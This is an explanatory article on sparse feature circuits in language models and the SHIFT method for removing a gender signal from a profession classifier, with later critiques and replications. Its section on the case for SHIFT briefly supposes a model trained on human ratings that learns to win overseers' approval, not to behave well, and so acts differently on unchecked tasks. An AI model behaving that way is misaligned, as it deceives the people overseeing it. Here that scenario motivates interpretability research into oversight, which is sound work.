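# Sparse feature circuits and the SHIFT debiasing experiment

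## How a sparse feature circuit is found and how much it explains

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside the network. A sparse feature circuit is one kind of explanation. It is a graph whose nodes are small, mostly readable pieces of a language model's internal activity, and whose links show how those pieces affect one another and a chosen output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tried it on English grammar and on a classifier that had learned gender instead of profession, and they corrected the classifier with a procedure called SHIFT.

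Earlier work on circuits mostly used components built into a model's architecture, such as single neurons or attention heads (units that move information from one word to another). These are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated behaviours. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers can instead train a detector for a concept they already have in mind, but then they find only what they look for. Marks and colleagues wanted interpretable units that required no prior guess about the mechanism, so that the method would also work on behaviour nobody had anticipated.

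### Activations, features and error terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block that moves information between positions and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that transforms the information at each position. A component's activation is the list of numbers it produces at one position. All the layers read from and add to a running total called the residual stream.

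A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. For an activation x,

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction the SAE has learned, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input (zero for most i), and b is a constant. A direction together with its strength is a feature. The SAE error term, ε(x), is whatever the sum fails to reconstruct. Training penalises a large error and a large total of feature strengths, and the second penalty pushes the SAE towards using few features at a time.

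Marks and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, using about two billion tokens. These SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, they used the public Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 features each. The Pythia SAEs for the residual stream used between 54 and 108 features per token on average and captured 85 to 96 percent of the variance. The missing variance matters, because replacing the real residual stream with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.05 for an attention SAE and 0.15 for an MLP SAE.

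The graph includes the error terms because the SAE reconstruction plus ε(x) equals the original activation exactly. Splicing the SAEs into the model therefore leaves its outputs unchanged, and any influence that the features miss appears as the influence of an error node. Without the error terms, the graph would describe a model with altered activations. However, each error node is a whole vector with no label, so nobody can interpret it.

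### Estimating what each component does

The method ranks features and error terms by their indirect effect, the change in an output measure when one internal component takes another value and the rest of the computation runs on. Take the clean input "The teacher" and the patch input "The teachers", and let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". To test one component a, a researcher runs the model on "The teacher", overwrites a with the value it has on "The teachers", and sees how far m moves:

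IE = m(clean input, with a set to its patch value) − m(clean input)

A large positive number means that this one component carries much of the information that the noun is plural.

Measured exactly, this takes a separate run for every component, and the Pythia SAEs alone contain over 600,000 features. The cheap substitute is a first-order estimate, also known as attribution patching:

IE ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a, at the clean value) × (patch value − clean value)

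Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for all components at once. The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean value, so if m is flat there and climbs steeply further on, the estimate is near zero while the true effect is large. Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences and found them good for most nodes but too low for the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. A plausible reason is that an early change passes through more layers, which gives the response more chances to become nonlinear.

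The researchers considerably improved the early-layer estimates by using integrated gradients, which they adopted for their experiments. This method averages the gradients at ten equally spaced points between the patch value and the clean value, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two values. It needs more computation because two nodes cannot share a pass when one is downstream of the other. When there is no natural pair of inputs, the researchers set the component to zero instead of a patch value.

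### Building the graph

The procedure itself is short.

1. Run the model on the inputs with the SAEs spliced in, and store every feature strength, every error term and the value of m.
2. Work backwards from m to get its gradient with respect to each of them.
3. Combine gradients and changes into an estimated indirect effect for each node, average over the dataset, and keep the nodes whose score exceeds a threshold in absolute size.
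4. Score the links. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d, multiply the rate at which m changes with d, the rate at which d changes with u while all nodes in between stay fixed, and the change in u between the two inputs. Keep the links above a second threshold.

The two thresholds for one of the Pythia grammar circuits were 0.1 and 0.01. Marks and colleagues picked such values by hand, partly so that they would not have too many features to label.

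The method combines scores across positions differently depending on the data. In sentences built from a template, the third word always plays the same role, so the method treats a feature at position three and the same feature at position five as separate nodes and averages each node's score over the examples. In ordinary text, positions have no fixed role, so the method sums a feature's effects over all positions before averaging over examples, and each feature appears only once.

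If the code simply computes the error term ε(x) as the activation minus its reconstruction, any change to a feature produces an equal and opposite change in the error, so the feature's gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when differentiating with respect to the features, and route gradients past the SAE so that earlier layers still receive the correct gradient.

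### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores measure how much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for. Both rely on ablation, here the replacement of a component by its average value over the dataset, so that it no longer carries information about the particular input. Write m(M) for the average of m in the full model, m(∅) for its average with every node ablated, and m(C) for its average with everything outside the circuit C ablated. Then

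faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same fraction computed for the rest of the model with the circuit ablated. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it should drive the behaviour.

As an invented example, suppose the model favours the right verb by 4.0 on average when intact and by 0.5 when every node is ablated. If the circuit alone reaches 3.3, its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the model without the circuit reaches 0.85, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1.

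### Results on subject-verb agreement

The main test was whether a model picks the verb form that matches the subject in four kinds of sentence. An example of the simplest kind is "The parents are". The harder kinds put a distracting phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The researchers used some pairs to find the circuits and other pairs to score them.

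A feature circuit of about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and one of about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain even half. The contrast was similar for completeness. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit destroyed the behaviour, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

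These counts make the features look somewhat better than they are, because an error node counts as one node although it holds a full activation vector. Marks and colleagues therefore also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing those for the attention and MLP blocks did modest harm, but removing those for the residual stream badly disrupted the model and limited the faithfulness that any circuit could reach. Jafari and colleagues (2025) found the same in *RelP*, using the same SAEs. So a good part of what the circuits explain depends on error nodes, which people can't interpret. The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early layers respond to specific words and the test sentences use different words from those used to find the circuits.

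The comparison with neurons has held up less well. The 2025 experiments treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons, but each coordinate is a linear mixture of the values computed inside the MLP, and nothing in the architecture gives it a role of its own. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B using the values before they are mixed. This made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features kept a small lead under integrated gradients but lost it under RelP, an estimate that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for the prompt at hand and requires one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Additional runs on Gemma-2-2B, one of the two original models, gave similar results. Features therefore don't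 in general give far smaller circuits than neurons, and the remaining argument for using them is that people can interpret them.

Marks and colleagues labelled the features in the circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girl that the teacher sees has". They describe two routes. In the first, features that respond to a singular or plural subject directly promote the matching verb form. In the second, features that mark the boundaries of the clause help carry the subject's number to its end. Gemma-2-2B also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase of a given number. In both models, this circuit shares over 85 percent of its features with the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, which suggests a common mechanism for the two constructions.

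The explanation is sensible, but it covers only a small part of the behaviour. To make it feasible to label every node, the researchers raised the threshold until the Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit had 223. Each circuit then had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which leaves about four fifths of the performance unexplained. The larger share reported for about 100 Pythia nodes is an average over all four sentence types, which may account for some of the difference.

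Raters scored the readability of the Pythia features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 100. For each unit, they saw the text on which it was most active and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when that unit was ablated.

| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 most influential for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 most influential for the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

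The difference is large, and larger still for features that matter to a task. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in the subject, recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of raters influenced the results. They also noticed that raters tended to label features by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar ("plural nouns"), which is a problem when the task is grammatical agreement. Finding a feature readable also doesn't show that its label is correct.

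In a final experiment, Marks and colleagues automated the search. They grouped passages of ordinary text by what happened inside Pythia-70M as it predicted the next token, then computed a circuit for each group. This produced thousands of circuits, most of them unlabelled.

### A replication on GPT-2-small

In a LessWrong post, David Udell and colleagues describe rebuilding the algorithm for GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and testing it on ordinary sentences, using five prompts one at a time. Working back through the graph from the output, they expect each node and link to add to the explanation, which is a demanding standard. In particular, the feature with the most influence on the prediction should make sense of the predicted word. They argue that if it doesn't, nothing further upstream can make up for it.

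By their count, it did so twice. For "Copyright (C", the model gave a closing bracket a probability of 82 percent, and the top feature promoted closing brackets. For "To be or not to be, that is the", the top feature promoted "question", the model's top prediction at 6 percent. For "Make America Great", the model gave "Again" a probability of 95 percent, but the top feature promoted capitalised transition words. For a line from the song "Good Morning Starshine", the top feature promoted computer code. For the remaining prompt, about the biggest name in basketball, the top feature promoted surnames that go with "Michael". Udell's team counts that as a miss, though it might be considered a partial success, since the model's answer was "Jordan".

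The links between features were more disappointing than the features themselves. Three features fed into the closing-bracket feature. The team could not interpret two of them, and the third was for casual exclamations. The "question" feature had nearly the same inputs, with two of the three nodes identical. Two unrelated predictions are unlikely to have the same causes, unless the shared nodes do something too generic to explain either one.

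This very small test used five prompts and one old model, relied on one team's reading of the top features, and had no faithfulness score. It was also more demanding than the agreement experiments. Comparing a pair like "teacher" and "teachers" cancels out everything except grammatical number, while scoring a single prompt on its prediction loss leaves in whatever helped produce the word. The result is therefore little evidence against the agreement circuits, but it is evidence against expecting the same procedure to explain an arbitrary sentence step by step.

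Udell's team attributes the problem to each SAE approximating the model at a single point, and concludes that such approximations do not combine into a full explanation. They prefer cross-layer transcoders, whose features span many layers, and cite Anthropic's success in using them to trace how its model Claude adds two-digit numbers. They did not run cross-layer transcoders on their own five prompts, so their diagnosis is a conjecture.

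### How feature circuits are built in 2025 and 2026

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic work that Udell's team had in mind, calls SAEs "suboptimal" for circuits because they break down a model's representations but not its computation. A nonlinear MLP usually lies between two SAE features, so the strength of the link between them is an estimate. A transcoder replaces that nonlinear step. If the researcher also freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values for the prompt, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the link weights are exact for the frozen model.

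In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. This shortens the graphs. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Part of the model's computation is still unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, its top prediction matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, so their graphs also keep error nodes. Because attention is frozen, the graphs can also leave out how the model reaches an answer. When the model chose 1945 in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph did not show how it made that choice. In July 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a way to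 break down attention too.

The short paths that Udell's team hoped would fix circuits may also make them inaccurate. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a toy model with a known mechanism. They found that a cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but a wrong account of how the model reached it. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this rewriting, and there were preliminary signs of it in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a case where features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other layer after layer in the per-layer graph, a pattern that the cross-layer graph cannot show.

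Finding a circuit has become much easier. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds transcoder graphs from a single prompt for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open tools stopped at 2 billion. Labelling the features and grouping related ones remained largely manual. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for both tasks, with useful results, though the grouping ignores where in the prompt a feature is active and how features influence one another. Labels also remain a weak point. In May 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread described transcoder features that are activated by similar text and promote similar words, yet have different effects on the model.

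Some researchers still build SAE circuits in the original style. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) splices Gemma Scope SAEs into Gemma-2-2B and keeps the error terms, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) learns the links between SAE features by sparse regression. Others have gone back to neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) returns to subject-verb agreement in the larger Pythia-1B and describes a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Its authors do not regard this circuit as the complete mechanism.

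## The authors' case for SHIFT

A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to use any signal that predicts the labels, including signals its makers didn't intend. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for removing an unintended signal need disambiguating labels, which are labelled examples where the intended and unintended signals predict different labels. To stop a classifier from using gender to tell nurses from professors, such a method needs some correctly labelled male nurses or female professors. SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) is for cases where nobody has these examples. A person inspects the features the classifier depends on and ablates those unrelated to the task.

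### Why the labels might be missing

Sometimes the examples of each class come from different sources. If every X-ray of a sick patient comes from one hospital and every X-ray of a healthy patient from another, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising the hospital, and no labelled example shows that this is a mistake.

Marks and colleagues are also concerned with a safety problem. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, but people may only be able to rate the easier tasks reliably. On those tasks, the overseer's approval and good behaviour predict the ratings equally well. A model that has learned to win approval therefore earns the same reward as one that has learned to behave well, but the two may act differently on tasks too hard for people to check. More basically, Marks and colleagues argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended it, however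 well it predicts the labels. A method that looks for weak predictors will miss an unintended signal that predicts the labels perfectly.

Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, turned this into a defined problem. Two classifiers always agree on a restricted range of inputs, but outside it one does the intended task and the other does something else. The researcher has to work out which is which without any labelled example on which they differ. Because their outputs on the restricted range are identical, the researcher has to look at their internal activity. In the hard version, the researcher has no classification data from outside the range, while in the relaxed version, the researcher has unlabelled inputs from outside it. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the hard version, although the experiment had only one classifier to judge.

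SHIFT works only if people can recognise the unintended signal, and its inventor, Marks, expects that they sometimes can't. One of the post's examples is an AI system that guards a diamond. A good classifier detects whether the diamond is in the vault, while a bad one detects whether the camera shows it there, so the two agree until somebody tampers with the camera. Marks expects the bad classifier to depend on features about cameras, which a person could recognise as suspicious. But he expects the feature-reading step to fail when one classifier detects true statements and the other detects statements that smart humans believe, because a person may be no better at telling a "true" feature from a "humans think this is true" feature than at judging the original outputs.

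Marks nonetheless called SHIFT the strongest demonstration so far that interpretability could help reduce existential risk from AI. The reasoning is that interpretability should be used on problems where ordinary training has nothing to work with. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks states the other half of the rule: "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Marks now leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models by their internal processes, and the research training programme MATS still refers applicants to the 2024 post for a description of this research direction.

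### A classifier that learns gender

The experiment needed a task with a perfectly misleading signal. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues had collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations to study gender bias in classifying people's jobs. They took each person's occupation from the opening sentence, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and inferred gender from the pronouns. The classifier sees only the text after that sentence, which can still reveal the job. For example, one biography that Marks and colleagues showed in a 2025 talk mentions 11 years as a nurse practitioner.

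Marks and colleagues kept only professors and nurses and made two sets. The ambiguous set contains male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so gender predicts the label perfectly. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Training can use only the ambiguous set, and the balanced set is used only for scoring.

To build the classifier, the researchers ran each biography through a language model, averaged the residual stream activations at one layer over all tokens, and fitted a logistic regression classifier to the averages. For Pythia-70M they used layer 4, the second to last, because it gave the best accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies. Many layers of Gemma-2-2B did equally well on that test, so for this model they made an exception and used the balanced set to choose a layer. They chose layer 22, where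 the biased classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

The Pythia classifier had mostly learned gender. On the balanced set, its output matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and their profession only 61.9 percent of the time. A correct answer on a male professor or female nurse counts towards both scores, while any answer on a male nurse or female professor counts towards exactly one. The two scores therefore imply about 99 percent profession accuracy on the first two groups and about 25 percent on the other two.

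### The four steps

SHIFT adapts an idea from work on image models. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) labelled the attention heads of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and ablated the heads that encoded location. They tested this on pictures of water birds and land birds with misleading backgrounds. In one version of CLIP, accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 47.7 to 72.9 percent with no further training, while the best of five random ablations reached 57.7 percent. The largest version they tried gained only about six points. SHIFT applies the same method to SAE features, which are much finer units than heads.

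1. Compute a feature circuit for the classifier on the ambiguous set, with the negative log probability of the correct label as the output measure.
2. Have a person inspect every feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same ambiguous data. In this experiment, the researchers retrained only the linear part and left the language model alone.

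SHIFT needs the list of features but doesn't use the links between them, so its success doesn't show whether those links are right.

The circuit had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers looked each one up on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which a feature is most active and the tokens it promotes. One attention feature in Pythia was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. They kept a residual stream feature that was active on nursing words, including "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant. They also kept some Gemma features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. These features can have large effects, but nobody could interpret them.

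Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT can remove unintended signals without anyone knowing beforehand what they are, and none of its four steps requires that knowledge. But the people judging the features had designed the data around gender, so the experiment did not test whether someone who didn't know this would judge the features the same way.

A commenter on Marks's post had a different worry, that SHIFT might have been getting disambiguating examples, only without labels. The passages used to interpret the features came from the Pile, a large general text collection that presumably includes female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies would have worked about as well, since a feature's activity on female pronouns would be visible there too. Using only those biographies, one could not rule out that the feature was active only on pronouns referring to nurses,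 but Marks considered that "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". Marks acknowledged that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

### Results

All figures are percentages on the balanced set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The ideal gender score is about 50, because a classifier that always gets the profession right matches the gender half the time.

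| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
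| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the true profession labels, so it shows what the same kind of classifier can do when the disambiguating labels are available. On Pythia, the original classifier's profession accuracy is 31.1 points below the oracle's. SHIFT recovers 26.6 of those points (about 86 percent) before retraining and all of them after. On worst-group accuracy, a harder test, SHIFT closes 76 percent of the gap before retraining and 96 percent after.

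Gemma depends much more on the final step, retraining. SHIFT alone lowers the gender score to 51.5, but worst-group accuracy is only 50.0 percent, which is chance level. Since the errors no longer correlate with gender, a likely explanation is that zeroing 43 features pushed the classifier's scores towards one of the two professions. Retraining can correct this, and it raises worst-group accuracy to 92.9 percent, almost as high as the oracle's.

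The gender score barely moved after retraining, although retraining could easily have brought the bias back because gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set. Any gender information left in the activations must have been harder for a linear classifier to use than the information about profession. This is the experiment's best evidence that the ablation removed the gender signal at its source.

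### What the comparisons rule out

Ablating randomly chosen SAE features, in the same number as SHIFT removes, changes almost nothing, so SHIFT's improvement does not come from simply damaging the model. However, the random features seem to come from the whole SAE dictionary, where most are inactive on any given biography. The experiment has no control that ablates random features from the circuit. Such a control would separate the contribution of human judgement from that of the search that found the circuit.

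The feature skyline comes closer to testing human judgement. It uses the balanced set, instead of a person's judgements, to find the circuit features that contribute most to gender accuracy, and ablates as many of them as SHIFT does. On Pythia, SHIFT matches the skyline's profession accuracy and beats its worst-group accuracy, 76.0 to 62.9, so the skyline is not a true upper limit. On Gemma, SHIFT does slightly worse than the skyline. Marks and colleagues conclude that people picked the best, or nearly the best, features to remove. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, particularly for Gemma. There, both selections took 43 features from the same 46, so they had to share at least 40 and could hardly have differed much. On Pythia, they had to share at least 43 of 55.

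Marks and colleagues also wanted to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. One typical neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on any token containing capital letters or numbers, which doesn't suggest either gender or profession. The neuron skyline therefore uses the balanced set instead of human judgment to choose 55 or 43 neurons, which gives it an advantage over SHIFT. It still does much worse than SHIFT on Pythia, and on Gemma it cuts worst-group accuracy from 18.2 to 5.6 percent. The researchers attribute this to the neurons most involved in gender also helping to identify the profession. But these neurons are coordinates of a component's output, as they were in the grammar experiments, where that choice put neurons at a disadvantage.

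Concept bottleneck probing is the only competing method that works under the same restrictions as SHIFT. Yan and colleagues (2023) developed the original for medical images in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*. In the version for biographies, the researchers choose 20 words related to the task, ten for nursing (such as "triage" and "medication") and ten for academic work (such as "tenure" and "dissertation"). The vector for each word is the language model's activation on the word's last token, minus the average over all 20 words. Each biography is represented by 20 numbers, the cosine similarities between its averaged activation and the word vectors. A linear classifier is trained on the ambiguous set using only these numbers, none of which is meant to measure gender.

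This takes no SAE and no reading of features, yet on Gemma it reaches 86.7 percent worst-group accuracy, far above SHIFT without retraining. SHIFT with retraining is the fairer comparison, because the probe method also involves training a classifier on the representation it ends up with. That version of SHIFT leads by 21.3 points on Pythia but by only 6.2 on Gemma. Two models are too few to tell whether the lead generally shrinks as models improve, but on Gemma, the stronger one, a list of 20 words delivered most of the benefit. The probe method requires someone to know which concepts matter to the task and name them in advance, whereas SHIFT requires someone only to recognise features that are irrelevant to it.

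In a later post, *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks says that the probe was the only reasonable baseline the team could think of under the task's assumptions. Marks grants that SHIFT would lose to methods that can collect data isolating gender, but defends the experiment as a "fair fight" between methods with the same limited resources. The team had overlooked the option of deleting gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier, which also needs no extra labels.

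## The case that the test was too easy

In a March 2025 forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Tim Hua found that deleting the gendered words worked about as well as SHIFT. Without calling SHIFT a bad method, Hua argues that telling professors from nurses is too simple a task to show that it is a good one. SAEs whose features responded only to particular words would have passed. Nearly all of Hua's experiments used Pythia-70M, but Hua expects the criticism to apply to Gemma-2-2B as well, because it concerns the data and not the model.

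### Ten features at the embedding

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers looked up in a fixed table. No attention block has run at this point, so "she" has the same embedding in every biography. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia's embeddings and on the layers above, and 10 of the 55 features they ablated came from the embedding SAE.

When Hua ablated only the 10 embedding features, profession accuracy on the balanced set was 85.6 percent and worst-group accuracy was 72.3 percent. Ablating all 55 features gave 88.5 and 76 percent. The 10 embedding features therefore account for about nine tenths of SHIFT's improvement before retraining. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 percent. Hua credits Diego Caples with first sharing the result for the 10 embedding features.

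Ablating an embedding feature is close to editing every word on a fixed list. The feature's strength depends only on the token, so one could find every token that activates it by running the SAE once over the model's vocabulary. Setting the feature to zero subtracts a fixed vector from each of those tokens wherever it occurs and doesn't change the embeddings of other tokens. Pythia's embedding SAE uses only about three features per token on average, so removing one can change a token's embedding considerably. The main difference from deleting the token is that it keeps its place in the sentence, its other features and its SAE error term. All later layers receive the edited embedding.

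This also helps explain why each partial ablation does well without the other. Gender information enters at the embedding and later features pass it on, so an ablation at either stage can interrupt it. A feature in layer 2 that is active on "she" is still a word detector, so the 84 percent from the other 45 features doesn't show that they respond to anything subtler than words. In an appendix, Marks and colleagues write that many nodes in this circuit "simply detect the presence of gendered pronouns or gendered names". Only a few respond to information about the profession.

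### How much of the circuit SHIFT needs

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had reported the embedding result in an appendix four months before the post. Marks was a co-author. The team wanted to turn SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs, so they trained their own biased classifier on professors and nurses and compared ablations at different places in Pythia-70M.

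All figures in the table are percentages on the balanced set. The first two rows of Hua's columns repeat the original experiment's results. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token instead of penalising their total strength.

| Where gender features are ablated | Hua: profession | Hua: worst group | Karvonen and colleagues: profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61.9 | 24.4 | 59 |
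| Embedding and layers 0 to 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 88 |
| Embedding only | 85.6 | 72.3 | 86 |
| Layers 0 to 4 only | 84 | 58.5 | 84 |
| Layers 3 and 4 only | – | – | 81 |
| Layers 3 and 4, residual stream only | – | – | 79 |
| Layer 4, residual stream only, one TopK SAE | – | – | 90 |

The two sets of figures agree closely where they overlap. The last row matters most for research on circuits. The original experiment used 16 SAEs, one at the embedding and three in each of five layers, and needed integrated gradients to estimate how a feature in an early layer affected a classifier several layers later. A feature in the residual stream at layer 4 needs no such estimate, because the classifier reads that layer directly. Karvonen and colleagues score it with a single product:

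attribution = (v · w) × (average strength on one class − average strength on the other)

Here v is the feature's direction and w is the classifier's list of weights. The score is large when the classifier is sensitive to that direction and the feature is more active on one class than the other. With saved activations, the whole evaluation takes seconds.

SHIFT ignores the links in the circuit. With one newer SAE at the right layer, it doesn't need to trace effects across layers either, which leaves only a ranked list of features. The experiment may still count in favour of SAE features, but it gives little reason to build circuits from them.

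Karvonen and colleagues describe two ways to select the features to ablate, and the appendix does not specify which one produced the 90 percent figure. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human who judges which features are relevant. In the other, a second classifier trained to predict gender identifies the features, which requires the labels that SHIFT is supposed to do without. If the second method was used, 90 percent is what a well-informed choice of features can achieve, and SHIFT might do worse without those labels.

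### Deleting the words

Hua's other main experiment used no SAE. Hua removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a linear classifier on the ambiguous set, again averaging activations over all tokens. The table compares the results with those of the original experiment.

| Classifier on Pythia-70M | Layer | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
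| Original | 4 | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Word deletion | 4 | 86.5 | not reported |
| Word deletion | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Oracle | 4 | 93.0 | 91.9 |

Hua then trained a classifier on averaged embeddings alone, without any of the model's layers. The embeddings came from a different model because Pythia's worked less well. With the gendered words deleted, this classifier reached 92.7 percent on the balanced set. An oracle trained on the same model's embeddings of the original text, using unbiased data, reached 89 percent. Hua notes that this ordering is specific to one random seed, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between single runs.

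Averaging over tokens is what makes word-level cues sufficient. If a biography has N tokens, E(t) is the embedding of token t, and the classifier has weights w and a constant c, then

score = c + (1/N) Σ w · E(tᵢ)

Each token contributes a fixed amount, w · E(t), regardless of its neighbours or position. The classifier is in effect a table of word weights, and the score is the average weight of the words in the biography, plus a constant. Training on the ambiguous set tends to give pronouns large weights, because they occur in most biographies and always match the label, while each job word occurs in only some.

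In an invented example, positive scores mean "nurse", "she" has a weight of 12, and "research" and "university" each have a weight of −6. All other words and the constant have a weight of zero. A female professor's biography of 60 tokens contains "she" four times, "research" three times and "university" twice. Its score is (48 − 18 − 12) / 60 = 0.3, so the classifier wrongly picks nurse. Without the four pronouns, the score is −30 / 56, or about −0.5, and the classifier correctly picks professor.

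In higher layers, the average also includes information the model has computed from context. But the residual stream also carries the embeddings up to those layers, so the classifier can still use something close to a weighted word count.

The paper that introduced the dataset already contained evidence that gendered words easily change predictions based on averaged embeddings. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on all 28 occupations, then removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". This changed 12.2 percent of predictions for a classifier using averaged word embeddings, 5.5 percent for one using a list of which words occur, and 4.6 percent for a recurrent network that processes the words in order.

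They had also tried deleting first names, pronouns and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms, which they called "scrubbing", and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. So the baseline that the SHIFT team overlooked was in the paper their data came from. After scrubbing, though, new classifiers could still predict a person's gender 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time on a sample balanced by gender and occupation. Words such as "husband" and "mother" were among the remaining clues. *What's in a Name?* (2019), which tests another debiasing method on the same biographies, reports that the method reduced bias less on scrubbed text, and suggests that this is because scrubbing had already removed most of the information about gender and race.

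Hua's deletions were less thorough, since the post does not list first names among the words removed. One biography it quotes contains "Alison is the mother of two", and both "Alison" and "mother" would remain after the deletions. The layer 1 classifier was still at least 89.2 percent accurate in every group, so the remaining clues were evidently too rare or too weak to outweigh words about hospitals and universities. This is good evidence that the task was easy, because a method could succeed by weakening the gender signal without removing it. Two similar occupations might have made the test harder, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a classifier may use gender to separate jobs that otherwise look alike, such as physician and surgeon.

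### Is the comparison fair?

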